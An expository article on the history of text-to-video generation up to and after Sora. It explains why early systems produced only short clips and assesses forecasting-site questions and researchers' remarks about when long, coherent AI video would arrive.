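# Forecasts of Coherent Text-to-Video Generation Before and After Sora

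## Text-to-video generation and the forecasts made about it

In text-to-video generation, a trained AI model produces a video from a written prompt, such as "a man in a red coat walks through a park". The field drew wide attention from late 2022, when Meta and Google showed systems that produced clips a few seconds long, and again on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI previewed Sora, with clips of up to a minute. In between, several researchers said that long, consistent, realistic video was far off, and many people remember Sora as proving them wrong. Forecasting websites also hold dated predictions about long video, one of them from years earlier, and not all of these agree with the researchers.

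### Frames, frame rate and consistency

A video is a sequence of still images called frames. In their survey of the field, *From Sora What We Can See*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) represent a video as a block of numbers whose four dimensions are time, colour, height and width. A text-to-video system has to fill in the whole block from a line or two of text.

The frame rate is the number of frames that play each second. At 24 frames a second, a common rate for film, a minute of video holds 1,440 frames. *Imagen Video* (2022), which describes an early Google system, includes a 5.3-second sample clip of autumn leaves falling on a lake to spell out the system's name. The clip measures 1280 × 768 pixels and plays at 24 frames a second. *Dreamix* (2023), a paper on video editing that used the same model, gives the frame count as 128. With three colour values per pixel, the clip contains about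 377 million numbers.

The same model began with a much smaller draft of 16 frames at 3 frames a second, which also lasts 5.3 seconds. The other 112 frames made the motion smoother without making the video longer, so neither a high frame count nor a sharp picture alone shows that a video is long. Forecasts about "better" AI video can come true on one of these measures and fail on another.

Length matters mostly because people, objects and scenery must keep their identity, shape and place from frame to frame, which is called temporal consistency. Suppose the man in the red coat passes behind a tree and is hidden for half a second, or 12 frames. When he comes out, he should have the same face, coat and height, and still be walking in the same direction. Filmed footage has this consistency because the man exists while the tree hides him. A model has to generate the man, and the prompt alone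 doesn't ensure that the same one reappears, because a different man in a different red coat would match it just as well.

*Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's system, describes what happens when coherence fails completely. Before the network had learned anything about time, it would turn one prompt into a set of different images, each faithful to the text, with no coherence between them. Milder failures produce flicker, because the fine detail that a model invents for one frame does not match the detail in the next. The tree is a harder test than flicker, because the model has to keep the man's appearance the same while he is hidden. OpenAI's February 2024 announcement, *Sora*, claimed that the company had solved the problem of keeping a subject the same while it is temporarily out of view. *Creating video from text*, OpenAI's longer version of the announcement,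 also reports failures, including a clip of wolf pups in which animals can appear from nowhere.

A minute of video offers many more chances for inconsistency than a two-second clip, in which a person barely has time to walk behind a tree and come out again. *What's next for generative video*, published in MIT Technology Review in March 2024, named consistency as the main reason the tools of the day produced only a few seconds at a time.

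Most of the systems in this history, including Sora, are diffusion models. A diffusion model generates an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It learns to do this during training by estimating the noise that engineers add to real pictures.

Meta's researchers published the text-to-video model Make-A-Video in September 2022. Google unveiled Imagen Video on 5 October, a week after Meta's announcement according to SiliconANGLE's *Google follows Meta in introducing text-to-video AI* (2022), and Google researchers published Phenaki the same month. Clips made with publicly available tools spread online in early 2023, and the open model VideoCrafter1 followed that October. OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024. Meta's Movie Gen came in October 2024, according to the running list in GISAXS's *AI video*. Google's Veo 3 came in 2025, and users had access to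 Sora 2 by 30 September 2025, when the programmer Willison (2025) posted a test clip on his weblog.

### Dates, probabilities and "some way off"

Some forecasts about AI video are dates or probabilities on public websites, and others are remarks in interviews or posts, so the two kinds need different handling.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform whose users predict future events and are scored for accuracy. It combines their forecasts into a community prediction based on the median, or middle value, with more weight on recent forecasts. One extreme forecast hardly moves a median, which makes it useful for this purpose. In the site's example, three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. It would still be 60% if the lowest forecast were 1%.

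When a question is about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible dates. The crowd gives the event a 25% chance of having happened by the lower quartile, 50% by the median and 75% by the upper quartile. The most relevant example here is Metaculus' *When will a generative model produce a realistic 2-minute video* (2019). The video had to be at least 256 × 256 pixels, a fifteenth of the pixels in an Imagen Video frame, so the question was more about length than sharpness. The lower quartile was 18 June 2022, the median 29 January 2023 and the upper quartile 31 December 2023. Half of the probability lay outside the roughly eighteen months between the quartiles, so a fair score has to take account of the whole distribution and not just the median.

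Manifold is a prediction market where users bet play money, called mana, on what will happen. A share in YES pays one mana if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, so the share's price can serve as a probability. In a market at 75%, traders will pay up to 75 mana for a possible return of 100. The price is less reliable when there is little money in the market, because a single large bet can move it a long way. Metaculus users state their probabilities directly instead of betting, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market.

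A forecast on either site is only as clear as its resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether and when the event has happened. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If the facts are too unclear to apply the criteria, the site's administrators resolve the question as ambiguous; if the facts are clear but the question was badly specified, they annul it. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Titles seldom include all the conditions, since Metaculus advises question writers to put the more complicated ones in the fine print. The resolution of the two-minute question depends heavily on the word "realistic" in its title.

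On Manifold, the creator of a market decides how it resolves and may use their own judgement. *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* required that most of the animal be in view, that the frame rate be good enough to judge the movement, and that the model not simply rework real footage. Its creator concedes that the last condition may be quite subjective, since little is public about the training data of the best models. Where the conditions leave a case open, the market resolves according to its "spirit", which is whether the AI seems to have an internal model of how animals look and move. Traders therefore have to predict the creator's judgement as well as the technology.

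The blogger Scott Alexander created a Manifold market on whether AI will be able to turn a prompt into a high-quality, full-length film by early 2028. Its traders argue about whether a complete script would count as "a prompt". One trader remarks that they are partly betting on how Alexander will decide.

Forecasts stated only in words lack criteria for judging whether they came true. In March 2024 Yishu Miao, chief executive of the video start-up Haiper, told MIT Technology Review, "We are some way off generating long, consistent videos from a single prompt." This gives neither a video length nor a number of years. If a system produced a faultless ninety-second clip in 2025, people could fairly disagree about whether Miao had been right. Some forecasts are not even attributed to anyone. In Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, the writer wonders when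 AI clips will reach 20 minutes or an hour and adds that "plenty of people believe it's impossible", without naming them.

Reports of difficulty can also be mistaken for predictions. In *Phenaki*, Villegas, Moraldo and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that although a video is essentially a sequence of images, a long coherent one was still hard to generate because good training data were scarce and the computing demands severe. *VideoCrafter1* (2023) gives 2 seconds as the limit of its two models, then discusses ways to extend it. Neither passage predicts when the difficulty would end, so neither should count as a failed forecast.

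Researchers' remarks often include reasons, which is an advantage over a community prediction that gives only a median date. When a researcher names an obstacle, such as a shortage of training data, later readers can check that claim even if the researcher gave no date.

### Checking the common story

According to the usual account, experts thought good long video was years away, and Sora surprised them. Some evidence supports this. MIT Technology Review wrote a month after the preview that the speed of progress had "stunned" the tech world, and Sun and colleagues write that existing studies had not achieved high-quality, minute-long video.

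People can be surprised by an event without having predicted that it would not happen, so the claim that experts were wrong needs dated statements from named experts, made before 15 February 2024. The Metaculus crowd gave a 75% chance of a realistic two-minute video by the end of 2023. Six weeks after that date, OpenAI showed clips half that long, so if the crowd was wrong, it expected too much too soon. Phenaki also complicates the usual account, because Villegas and colleagues reported videos lasting minutes as early as October 2022. Whether those videos were good enough to count depends on a definition that nobody had agreed on.

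So the account may be true of some forecasters and false of others. Finding out takes several steps, in order, and the first is to establish what people could see when they spoke. Metaculus closed the two-minute question on 31 December 2021, about nine months before Make-A-Video, so its forecasters had seen none of the systems in the chronology above. A researcher interviewed in late 2023 had seen nearly all the early systems and knew that the clips were still short. They were forecasting from different positions, and hindsight makes both look simpler than they were.

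The next step is to collect the forecasts, and the risk is selection bias. A search for embarrassing quotations will find some, and they will seem to confirm the usual account whether or not it is right. The collection therefore has to include hopeful forecasts as well as gloomy ones. On its pages about public figures, Metaculus sensibly accepts only predictions the person made, not those made by spokespeople, and prefers original sources to later reports.

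The milestone has to be defined before anyone compares it with the clips. The definition should say whether the video must last one minute or two, whether it must be generated in a single pass or can be joined from several clips, and whether a company's own demonstration counts or outsiders must be able to run the system. The last choice matters a great deal for Sora, because in February 2024 OpenAI gave access only to red teamers, who test a system for possible harms, and to a number of artists, designers and filmmakers. Anyone who settles these points after looking at the clips can change the date on which the milestone was reached, and therefore how every forecaster is judged.

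The forecasts can then be scored. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* rejects the method of giving forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the correct answer, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance would expect to score an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting 80%, but 0.8 by reporting 100%.

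Even a proper score for a single event, such as Sora's arrival, cannot establish whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and checking this takes many questions. If a crowd gave a 25% chance to "later than 2023", one late arrival cannot show that 25% was wrong. Remarks like "some way off" cannot be scored, so the best available test is whether the reasons behind them held up.

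The last step is to follow what forecasters said after Sora's preview, because those who corrected a mistaken view did better than those who kept it. The date of each statement matters. Miao's "some way off" appeared a month after the preview, so it can be used as evidence of how far Sora changed the opinion of one rival's chief executive, but not as an example of a forecast that Sora proved wrong.

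## How the systems of 2022 and 2023 worked and why their clips were short

Meta's Make-A-Video, Google's Imagen Video and Alibaba's ModelScope, which anyone could run from early 2023, all began a clip by generating 16 frames. Make-A-Video and Imagen Video then used further networks to add frames in between and enlarge the picture. Phenaki used a different method and reached two minutes, at a low resolution and with a new prompt every few seconds. The number of frames a model could process at once largely determined what people saw before Sora, and the technical argument that long video was hard starts from this limit.

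### Make-A-Video: an image model with layers for time

Meta's team built Make-A-Video on a text-to-image model because there were plenty of captioned images but little captioned video. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Make-A-Video* (2022), the company's announcement of 29 September, the system learns what the world looks like from captioned images and how it moves from uncaptioned video. Singer and colleagues used about 2.3 billion images with English captions and some 20 million video clips, and ignored any captions the clips had. The model can learn what "drinking coffee" refers to from captioned photographs, for example, and how a hand lifts a cup from uncaptioned footage.

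To make a clip, five networks run one after another:

1. The first converts the prompt into an image embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the content of a picture. No later network receives the text.
2. The second generates 16 frames of 64 × 64 pixels from the embedding.
3. The third puts four new frames into each of the 15 gaps between those frames, for a total of 76.
4. The fourth enlarges the frames to 256 × 256 pixels, processing them together so that the new detail matches from one to the next.
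5. The fifth enlarges each frame separately to 768 × 768.

The team then shrank the output to 512 × 512 for display because it looked cleaner. A 76-frame clip lasts 3.2 seconds at 24 frames a second, but the user can vary the frame rate.

The second network, which is the most important, started as an image generator made mainly of two kinds of layer. Convolutional layers combine each point in the picture with its neighbours, while attention layers let each point draw on every other point. After each of these layers, Meta's researchers inserted a new one that relates the contents of a single position in the picture across the 16 frames. The new layers had no effect at first, so the network kept its ability to make images while it learned about motion.

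A more direct design would relate every point in every frame to every point in all the others, but Singer and colleagues call this "outright infeasible" because of the memory it needs. The last network works on one frame at a time, also to save memory, which can cause flicker. To reduce this risk, they gave every frame the same starting noise so that the network would tend to invent similar detail in each.

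The usual tests of quality covered even shorter stretches of video. To compare Make-A-Video with earlier systems, Singer and colleagues used a standard score whose evaluation network takes 16 frames, or about half a second of video. They objected that this was too short for practical use but reported the score because earlier papers had. A model could therefore set a record on the test without any evidence that its output would stay coherent for three seconds.

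### Imagen Video: seven models in a chain

Google's Imagen Video also starts from a tiny draft, but it reaches full size in more steps. The project page for *Imagen Video* gives the output at every stage:

| Step | Task | Frames | Frame size in pixels | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate a draft from the prompt | 16 | 40 × 24 | 3 |
| 2 | Add frames | 32 | 40 × 24 | 6 |
| 3 | Enlarge | 32 | 80 × 48 | 6 |
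| 4 | Enlarge | 32 | 320 × 192 | 6 |
| 5 | Add frames | 64 | 320 × 192 | 12 |
| 6 | Add frames | 128 | 320 × 192 | 24 |
| 7 | Enlarge | 128 | 1280 × 768 | 24 |

The duration is 5.3 seconds in every row. The draft contains 15,360 pixels across all its frames, and the finished clip contains about 126 million, or 8,192 times as many. The first model determines what happens in the scene, and the other six add finer detail to its appearance and motion.

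Each model in the chain generates its whole block of frames at once, rather than one frame after another. *Imagen Video* reports that this was important for temporal coherence. But the size of the block fixes the length of the clip. Only the first model uses attention along the time axis. The models that add or enlarge frames use convolutions instead, which relate only nearby frames and need less memory. In early experiments, the Google team saw no significant gain from using attention in these later models, and suggests that the first model's draft had already made the frames consistent with one another.

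Consistency was good but imperfect, even within five seconds. One set of samples shows rotating objects, including a Victorian house and a car made of sushi. The researchers say the objects roughly keep their structure, but the consistency over a rotation "is not exact".

### Phenaki: two minutes from a sequence of prompts

Villegas and colleagues had submitted their paper on Phenaki anonymously to a machine-learning conference, and it circulated online on the day of Meta's announcement. Phenaki works with tokens, as a language model does, instead of using diffusion. Each token is a code from a fixed list of 8,192 and stands for a small piece of video.

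The first component compresses video into these tokens. It handles 11 frames of 128 × 128 pixels at a time, or about 1.4 seconds of video at Phenaki's 8 frames a second. It cuts the first frame into squares of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. It takes the remaining ten frames in pairs, because consecutive frames look so alike that one token can cover the same square in both. That adds 5 × 256 = 1,280 tokens, for a total of 1,536. The 11 frames contain 540,672 colour values, 352 times the number of tokens. In a comparison by Villegas and colleagues, methods that encoded each frame separately needed 2,560 tokens for ten frames.

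The second component generates tokens from the prompt. All the tokens start blank. The component predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions, blanks the rest and repeats the process. The paper's videos were made with 48 rounds of this. The first component then turns the finished tokens back into frames.

A single window of 11 frames is shorter than a Make-A-Video clip. Phenaki makes longer videos through autoregressive generation, which means producing a video piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on those before it. It takes the last few frames it has made, typically five, converts them back into tokens and generates what comes next, from either the same prompt or a new one. With five old frames in the window, each extension adds six new frames, or three-quarters of a second. The procedure sets no maximum length.

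The longest video on Villegas and colleagues' project page lasts 2 minutes 28 seconds. The team made it with an older version of Phenaki and enlarged the output with a separate model. At the settings in the paper, a video of that length would take almost 200 extensions. The video follows 19 prompts, about one every eight seconds. It starts with a motorcycle ride through a busy street and into the woods. Later, the camera moves between houses, a robot dances a tango, and the video ends by zooming out from a coastal city.

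These prompts are a weak test of consistency. Much of the video is in the first person, so no central character has to keep the same face. The backyard in the middle of the story "becomes empty" before the elephant arrives and again before the robot does, and nothing that leaves has to come back looking the same. The video is good evidence that Phenaki could keep a scene moving and changing for over two minutes, but much weaker evidence that it could show one person consistently for that long.

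The paper's main example contains a visible fault. A teddy bear swims in the ocean for three prompts, then morphs into a panda when the fourth prompt specifies one. Villegas and colleagues explain that the model usually takes the shortest path to a new prompt. They also warn that many samples will not match the caption perfectly and that the quality is not yet indistinguishable from real video. The original frames have a quarter of the pixels that Metaculus required for its two-minute question, so the videos could meet that condition only after enlargement. In one experiment, the team enlarged the frames with part of Imagen Video, combining Phenaki's length with the other system's sharper picture to make a short story about a surfing penguin.

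Whether Phenaki had already solved long video depends partly on whether the user or the model has to supply the story. *BioVid* (2026), a paper about models that learn from data when a video should end, attributes the length of Phenaki's videos to splitting the prompt into stages and to continuation from outside the model. The user makes the video longer by writing more prompts. Miao's 2024 remark was about video from a single prompt, so Phenaki's results did not contradict it.

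### What the public could use in 2023

Google released neither of its systems, citing the risk of harmful content, and Meta promised only a future demonstration when it announced its own. So for several months, most people could judge the technology only by clips its developers had chosen.

In March 2023, Alibaba's researchers put ModelScope and an online demonstration of it on the web. They described the model that August in *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). They had built it by adding layers for time, much as Meta had done, to Stable Diffusion, a well-known open image model. About 0.5 billion of the model's 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, deal with time. The output is 16 frames of 256 × 256 pixels. *FETV* (2023), a benchmark study of text-to-video models, ran ModelScope at 8 frames a second, which gives two-second clips,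 and needed about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount found on a high-end gaming card. The same study generated three-second clips with ZeroScope, a descendant of ModelScope that its makers adapted for widescreen.

The best-known ModelScope video is "Will Smith eating spaghetti", which a Reddit user posted in late March 2023. It lasts about 20 seconds, but the user made it by joining ten two-second clips. The actor's features distort as he eats, and he looks different from one clip to the next. People have since used the video as a reference point for how bad early AI video was. It shows what a free 16-frame model could do. The Imagen Video samples from five months earlier were far better, so anyone who judged the whole field by the spaghetti video would have underestimated the private systems.

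It also shows why the total length of a video is a poor measure of what a model can do. Single-generation length, the longest clip a system produces in one pass without joining or extending clips, is more informative. For ModelScope this was two seconds, however long the finished video was.

Runway, a start-up in New York, opened its commercial service Gen-2 to the public in mid-2023. Gen-2 produced about four seconds of video at a time. Users could lengthen a clip by clip extension, in which the system generates a new clip that continues from the end of the last one, but the total stayed below 20 seconds. In November Stability AI released Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a still image. One version generates 14 frames and another generates 25, so at 7 frames a second their clips last two seconds and about three and a half seconds, respectively.

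Google published *Lumiere* (2024) in January 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI previewed Sora. Its base model generates the full clip at a coarse resolution, instead of drafting a few widely spaced frames and filling the gaps later, and a second model enlarges the result. The clips have 80 frames and last five seconds at 16 frames a second, so the base model handled five times as many frames in one pass as the first model in Imagen Video.

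### The technical case that long video was hard

The papers from this period contain the parts of an argument that coherent video of a minute or more would be very difficult. Put together, it has four premises:

1. If a model generates a whole video in one pass, the memory and computation it needs grow faster than the length of the video.
2. Captioned video for training is scarce, and most of it is short.
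3. If a system chains short clips instead, errors build up from clip to clip.
4. A chained system also loses the identity of people and objects, because each new clip depends on only the last few frames.

Both available ways to generate a minute of video were bad, because a single pass required too much compute and a chain of clips would drift or break.

The first premise comes from the way attention works. Each element draws on every other, so *n* elements require *n*² comparisons. The 1,440 frames in a minute are 11.25 times as many as the 128 in an Imagen Video clip. If a model applied full attention to every point in every frame, the work would grow by a factor of 11.25², or about 127. If the clip took one minute to compute, the minute-long video would take more than two hours. It would also need more memory, because a standard implementation has to hold the data for all the frames at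 once, and a longer running time doesn't reduce that requirement. *Video Diffusion Models* (2022), the Google paper that introduced the approach behind Imagen Video, describes changes to fit the data into the memory of the available chips, and its models generate a fixed number of frames.

The factor of 127 overstates the problem for the systems of the time, because they avoided full attention. If a video has *F* frames and the model divides each frame into *N* positions, full attention takes (*FN*)² comparisons. Make-A-Video and ModelScope instead apply attention within each frame and then across frames at each position, which takes *FN*² + *NF*² comparisons. ModelScope compresses each frame to a 32 × 32 grid, so *N* is 1,024. For its 16 frames, full attention would take about 268 million comparisons, while the split version takes about 17 million.

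The split also slows the growth in comparisons as the video gets longer. At the same *N*, going from 128 frames to 1,440 raises the number of comparisons from 151 million to 3.6 billion, or about 24 times, instead of 127 times without the split. The computation for convolutions grows only in proportion to the number of frames, by 11.25 times. Starting from a draft at 3 frames a second reduces the computation, since a minute then has 180 frames, but that is still 11.25 times the 16 frames in the first step of Imagen Video. Generating a minute in one pass would therefore have taken between ten and a hundred-odd times as much computation as a five-second clip, depending on the design.

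This premise was true, and *HiStream* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still describes the quadratic cost of diffusion models as the bottleneck for high-resolution video. It also reports that one version of its system runs 107.5 times faster than the baseline. The system saves computation partly by generating the video in chunks with a fixed amount of stored context, which is similar to Phenaki's way of keeping the cost of each step constant.

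Villegas and colleagues compare image collections that have billions of captioned pictures with WebVid, a video collection that has about ten million captioned clips. They trained Phenaki on roughly 15 million captioned videos, and the Imagen Video team had 14 million. Both teams added hundreds of millions of captioned images to make up for the shortage of video. The Phenaki team found that when half of the training examples were images instead of none, the model matched pictures to text better and could learn styles missing from its videos, such as pencil drawing. But its score for realistic motion worsened from 168.9 to 239.7 (lower is better).

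The training clips were also short. Wang and colleagues put the typical length in WebVid at about 30 seconds, but ModelScope trained on only about five seconds of each clip, using 16 frames taken at 3 frames a second. Phenaki trained on 1.4 seconds at a time. Neither model's training included an example of a person walking out of view and returning half a minute later, so neither could learn directly from data what should happen. Villegas and colleagues add that no dataset paired videos with stories told in stages, so they had to build the ability to follow such stories into the system's design.

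The third premise concerns errors in chaining. Villegas and colleagues explain in the conference version of their paper that Phenaki extends a video by converting its own last frames back into tokens. If those frames contain a smeared hand, it becomes part of the input to the next step. During training the starting frames come from real footage, where hands are intact, so the model has learned little about repairing its own errors.

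A simple calculation shows how quickly small risks add up. Twelve clips of five seconds make a minute. Assume that each clip has a 95% chance of holding together and that failures are independent of each other. The chance that all twelve hold is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 54%. The 95% is invented for the illustration, and no paper from the period reports such a rate. The result is very sensitive to it:

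| Chance that one clip holds | Chance that all twelve hold |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

When each extension is shorter, a video of the same length needs more of them, so each must succeed more reliably. A Phenaki video of about two and a half minutes needs 200 extensions. Even if each had a 99% chance of success, the video would have only a 13% chance of containing no failures.

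The calculation also assumes that clips fail independently, which is doubtful. If damage in one clip makes damage in the next more likely to spread or worsen, a failure has larger consequences than the calculation allows for. But some prompts are much easier than others. If half of all prompts never fail and the other half fail in 10% of clips, the average success rate is still 95%, but the chance of a clean minute rises to 64% because the failures are concentrated in the difficult half. A user can do better by checking each clip and regenerating the bad ones. At a 95% success rate, getting twelve good clips takes fewer than 13 attempts on average. This works only for faults that someone can spot immediately. A face that changes slightly in every clip might pass each check and still be a different face after a minute.

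Keeping a person's identity consistent is a separate difficulty, as the man in the red coat from the previous section shows. Suppose he stays behind the tree for a full second. At Phenaki's 8 frames a second, he is missing from eight frames. The system conditions the next piece on the last five, so its only information about him is the prompt. It will generate a man in a red coat, but nothing ensures that his face will be the same. This can happen even if every piece is flawless and every join is smooth. A model that processes the whole clip at once, like Imagen Video's first model, can use the frames from before he went behind the tree, but only within its 5.3 seconds.

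### Obstacles of cost and obstacles of principle

The growth of memory and computation is only a practical limit. It does not rule out generating a minute of video in one pass on larger machines or with better compression. The shortage of training data was also a practical limit, since plenty of video existed and lacked only captions, which people or other models could write, as OpenAI later had a model do for Sora.

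The loss of identity is a stronger candidate for an obstacle in principle, but only if the window is fixed. No improvement to the network can recover a face that appears neither in the frames the model receives nor in the prompt, but engineers can choose a longer window or have the system store a reference image of each character. The limit is then again memory and computation. Similarly, a chain of imperfect steps will eventually fail as errors build up, but a minute of video requires only a limited number of steps, and the argument sets no minimum error rate.

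The *Imagen Video* paper cites 2022 research by William Harvey and colleagues that used diffusion models to generate videos of up to 25 minutes, although only in a restricted domain. The hard part was making long videos that looked realistic and could show any subject.

The researchers' accounts of their systems' limits fit this reading, and none of the researchers called long video impossible. Singer and colleagues list longer videos with multiple scenes and events as future work. In the same passage, they say their model cannot learn some things from captioned photographs, such as the difference between waving a hand from left to right and from right to left. The limitations section of *Imagen Video* covers harmful content and social bias but not length. Villegas and colleagues expected the conflict between varied content and realistic motion to ease as video datasets grew in size and quality.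 Wang and colleagues blamed poor picture quality and broken motion on the difficulty of training.

To conclude that a hard problem was also many years from being solved, a forecaster had to assume that the obstacles would shrink slowly. Two results in the *Imagen Video* paper pointed to fast progress. The team tested the first model in the chain at 0.5, 1.6 and 5.6 billion parameters, found clear improvement with each increase in size and concluded that larger models would probably do better still. It also trained versions of all seven models that needed fewer steps, which cut the time for a batch of clips from 618 seconds to 35 with little change in quality. Twelve batches in a row would then take seven minutes instead of about two hours.

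The length of video that Google's best-known diffusion systems produced in a single generation barely changed between late 2022 and early 2024. Imagen Video produced 5.3 seconds in October 2022, and Lumiere produced five seconds in January 2024. Resolution, motion and public access all improved in those fifteen months, but the published clip lengths did not reflect that progress.

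## Forecasts that named a date or a probability

Before Sora, few people gave a date or probability for the arrival of long AI video. The most relevant forecast came from a Metaculus crowd that finished forecasting by the end of 2021, before any of the systems in the previous section existed. Most later numerical forecasts were about feature films, and a two-hour film is 120 times as long as the longest clips in OpenAI's preview.

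### A realistic two-minute video

Metaculus opened its two-minute question on 2 September 2019 and closed it on 31 December 2021, and 74 people made forecasts. The median forecast, 29 January 2023, was 13 months after the closing date. The forecasters collectively gave a 75% probability to dates up to the end of 2023, about 23% to dates from 2024 to August 2031, and 1.7% to any later date.

These figures may not describe what 74 people believed on the last day of 2021. Some of them could have entered a forecast in 2019 and never updated it, so even with more weight on recent forecasts, the figures can mix opinions from a 28-month period.

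The title specifies a video from "a generative model" and doesn't mention a text prompt. A model that had learned only one kind of scene, such as the view from a moving car, might therefore have qualified, which is much easier than generating whatever a user describes. William Harvey and colleagues were making long videos in a restricted domain by 2022. Some of the 74 may have had this sort of model in mind, so their early median is weaker evidence of optimism about text-to-video than it appears. The title also doesn't specify whether the two minutes could be several clips joined together.

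In August 2025, a year and a half after Sora's preview, Metaculus still listed the question as waiting to be resolved, so the forecasters had no official score. The scheduled resolution date is 2 January 2031. Someone may already have made such a video without administrators having ruled on it.

### A feature film by early 2028

In *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023*, Alexander (2023) reviewed his old forecasts and made new ones for 1 January 2028. He published them in February, and Bayesian Investor replied on the 24th with *5 Year Predictions* (2023). Alexander imagined giving an AI two dollars and asking for a 120-minute crossover between Star Wars and Star Trek. He didn't expect AI to get that far in five years, but thought a "short cartoony YouTube clip" might be possible. He put the chance of a short cartoon that roughly matched the request at 40%, and the chance of a film equal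 in quality to existing big-budget movies at 2%.

The 40% is hard to interpret because Alexander didn't say how long the cartoon had to be. If a few seconds counted, the prediction had arguably already come true, since Make-A-Video and Imagen Video had been producing short clips from prompts for months. He put the prediction under making "a movie to your specifications", which suggests he meant something with a story. It is also unclear whether the 40% includes the 2%, but either way he thought it more likely than not that AI would fall short of even the cartoon.

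He also put the film question to traders on Manifold, who bet on whether an AI will be able to "generate a full high-quality movie to a prompt" in early 2028. The example is again a 120-minute crossover. Under the market's criteria, the film should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film", but it "doesn't have to pass a full Turing Test as long as it's pretty good", so viewers may be able to tell that a machine made it. A private system could also count if its existence is confirmed.

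Alexander (2024), in *Mantic Monday 2/19/24*, writes that the market opened a year earlier and stood at about 30% just before Sora, fifteen times his own 2%. Part of the gap may be real disagreement, but the market's condition is also easier to satisfy, because "pretty good" is a lower standard than equal to a big-budget film. A trader on Manifold later reminded the others of the 2% and warned that Alexander would not "bend over backwards" to resolve the market as YES.

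Alexander remarked that the price had fallen a good deal between late 2023 and early 2024, and that he did not know why. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, said that a trader called Mira had sold all their shares at the start of the year, apparently on retiring from the site. Selling YES shares lowers the price, just as betting on NO does. If the reader was right, much of the drop had nothing to do with AI video. But the reader was relying partly on memory, and the same discussion includes a complaint that sales are hard to trace in Manifold's logs. A sale in January also can't explain a fall that had begun in 2023. Another reader thought that nobody really knew the answer and that traders were "just guessing what everybody else will guess".

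### Questions on other events

Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* opened on 13 June 2023. By March 2025 its median was July 2030, with the middle half of the probability between July 2027 and December 2035. Alexander gave 2030 as the site's forecast on 19 February 2024, apparently from the same question. Both figures date from after Sora's preview, Alexander's by four days, so neither measures opinion before it.

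Alexander described the Manifold and Metaculus questions as the same. One of his readers disagreed, because the Manifold market concerns a film made from a single prompt, whereas the Metaculus question lets a person write the whole script and edit the result, as long as AI creates all the pictures and sound. But Metaculus requires critical acclaim, which is a much higher standard than Manifold's "pretty good", so it is not obvious which event should come first.

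The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix, Hulu, Disney+* (2023) set a minimum length of 20 minutes and a deadline of 1 September 2023. Work made by feeding filmed footage into an AI generator also counted. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and there was no such release. A forecaster who expected a great technical advance that summer could still have answered 1%, since a streaming service would also have had to acquire and release the film before September.

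Vincent Luczkow created a series of Manifold markets on whether there would be realistic AI video from natural-language descriptions by the start of a given year. Luczkow's *Manifold Creator* page gives 3% for 2023, 6% for 2024 and 4% for 2025, with between 101 and 202 traders in each market. A related market on "reasonably good video ads" by the start of 2024 attracted 425 traders and is listed at 4%. All four have resolved, and the percentages are presumably their last prices. If so, they reflect what traders thought close to each deadline, when most of the evidence was in, rather than a year ahead. The 2025 figure was only 4% even though the deadline came more than ten months after Sora's preview, probably because traders expected a strict reading of "realistic".

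Alexander's prediction contest for 2023 drew by far the largest crowd, with 3,295 people entering the first stage (Alexander, 2023, *Stage 2 Of Prediction Contest*). It had 50 questions, each answered with a probability from 1% to 99%, and Alexander judged the outcomes himself (Metaculus, 2022, *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest*). The last question evidently concerned text-to-video, because a reader of Astral Codex Ten objected in December 2022 that Imagen Video had already met its criteria. Another reader said that for seven questions, including this one, most of their uncertainty was about how Alexander would judge the outcome. The answers would therefore be a poor guide to what entrants thought about the technology.

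One market, Manifold's *By 2024-10-01, will ChatGPT Plus users be able to generate >=10 seconds* (2024), did specify a clip length, and it concerned OpenAI's paying subscribers. A trader betting on YES argued that video was the logical next step after DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and noted that Runway and its competitor Pika could already make about five seconds. The trader didn't mention Sora, so the comment probably dates from before the preview. The video had to come from an OpenAI model, and the market would resolve NO if the company launched the feature in August and withdrew it in September. A minute of excellent video wouldn't count either if subscribers couldn't make any themselves.

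### Essayists, investors and film-makers

*Synthetic Media and The Future of Film* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, was published four months before Make-A-Video. The writer assumed that video would improve as quickly as text-to-image models had, which would bring near-photorealistic clips "within the next several years, however short those videos might be". At half that speed, the clips would still arrive within the decade. The writer attached no probability to these forecasts, and declined to give a date for a feature film made on demand, inviting readers to imagine it as far away as they liked.

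New research quickly changed part of this forecast, and the writer came to expect rapid progress in clips but still not films any time soon. On 27 May 2022 the writer added a note about a 90-minute generated video of a car driving along a road. It looked like an old low-resolution YouTube upload, but the writer thought a solution to coherence might be near. On 29 May the writer still called the best text-to-video results "a far cry" from anything useful for making a film. By 8 June, after two more models, the writer thought a video system could reach the general public, as DALL-E had done for images, by the last quarter of 2022. The original essay had put that several years away.

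Forecasts from 2023 were just as vague. On 16 June, the blogger z0u (2023) wrote in *Generative AI predictions* that 2024 "may even see the dawn" of automated comics and short films. The words "may" and "dawn" make this forecast hard to prove wrong.

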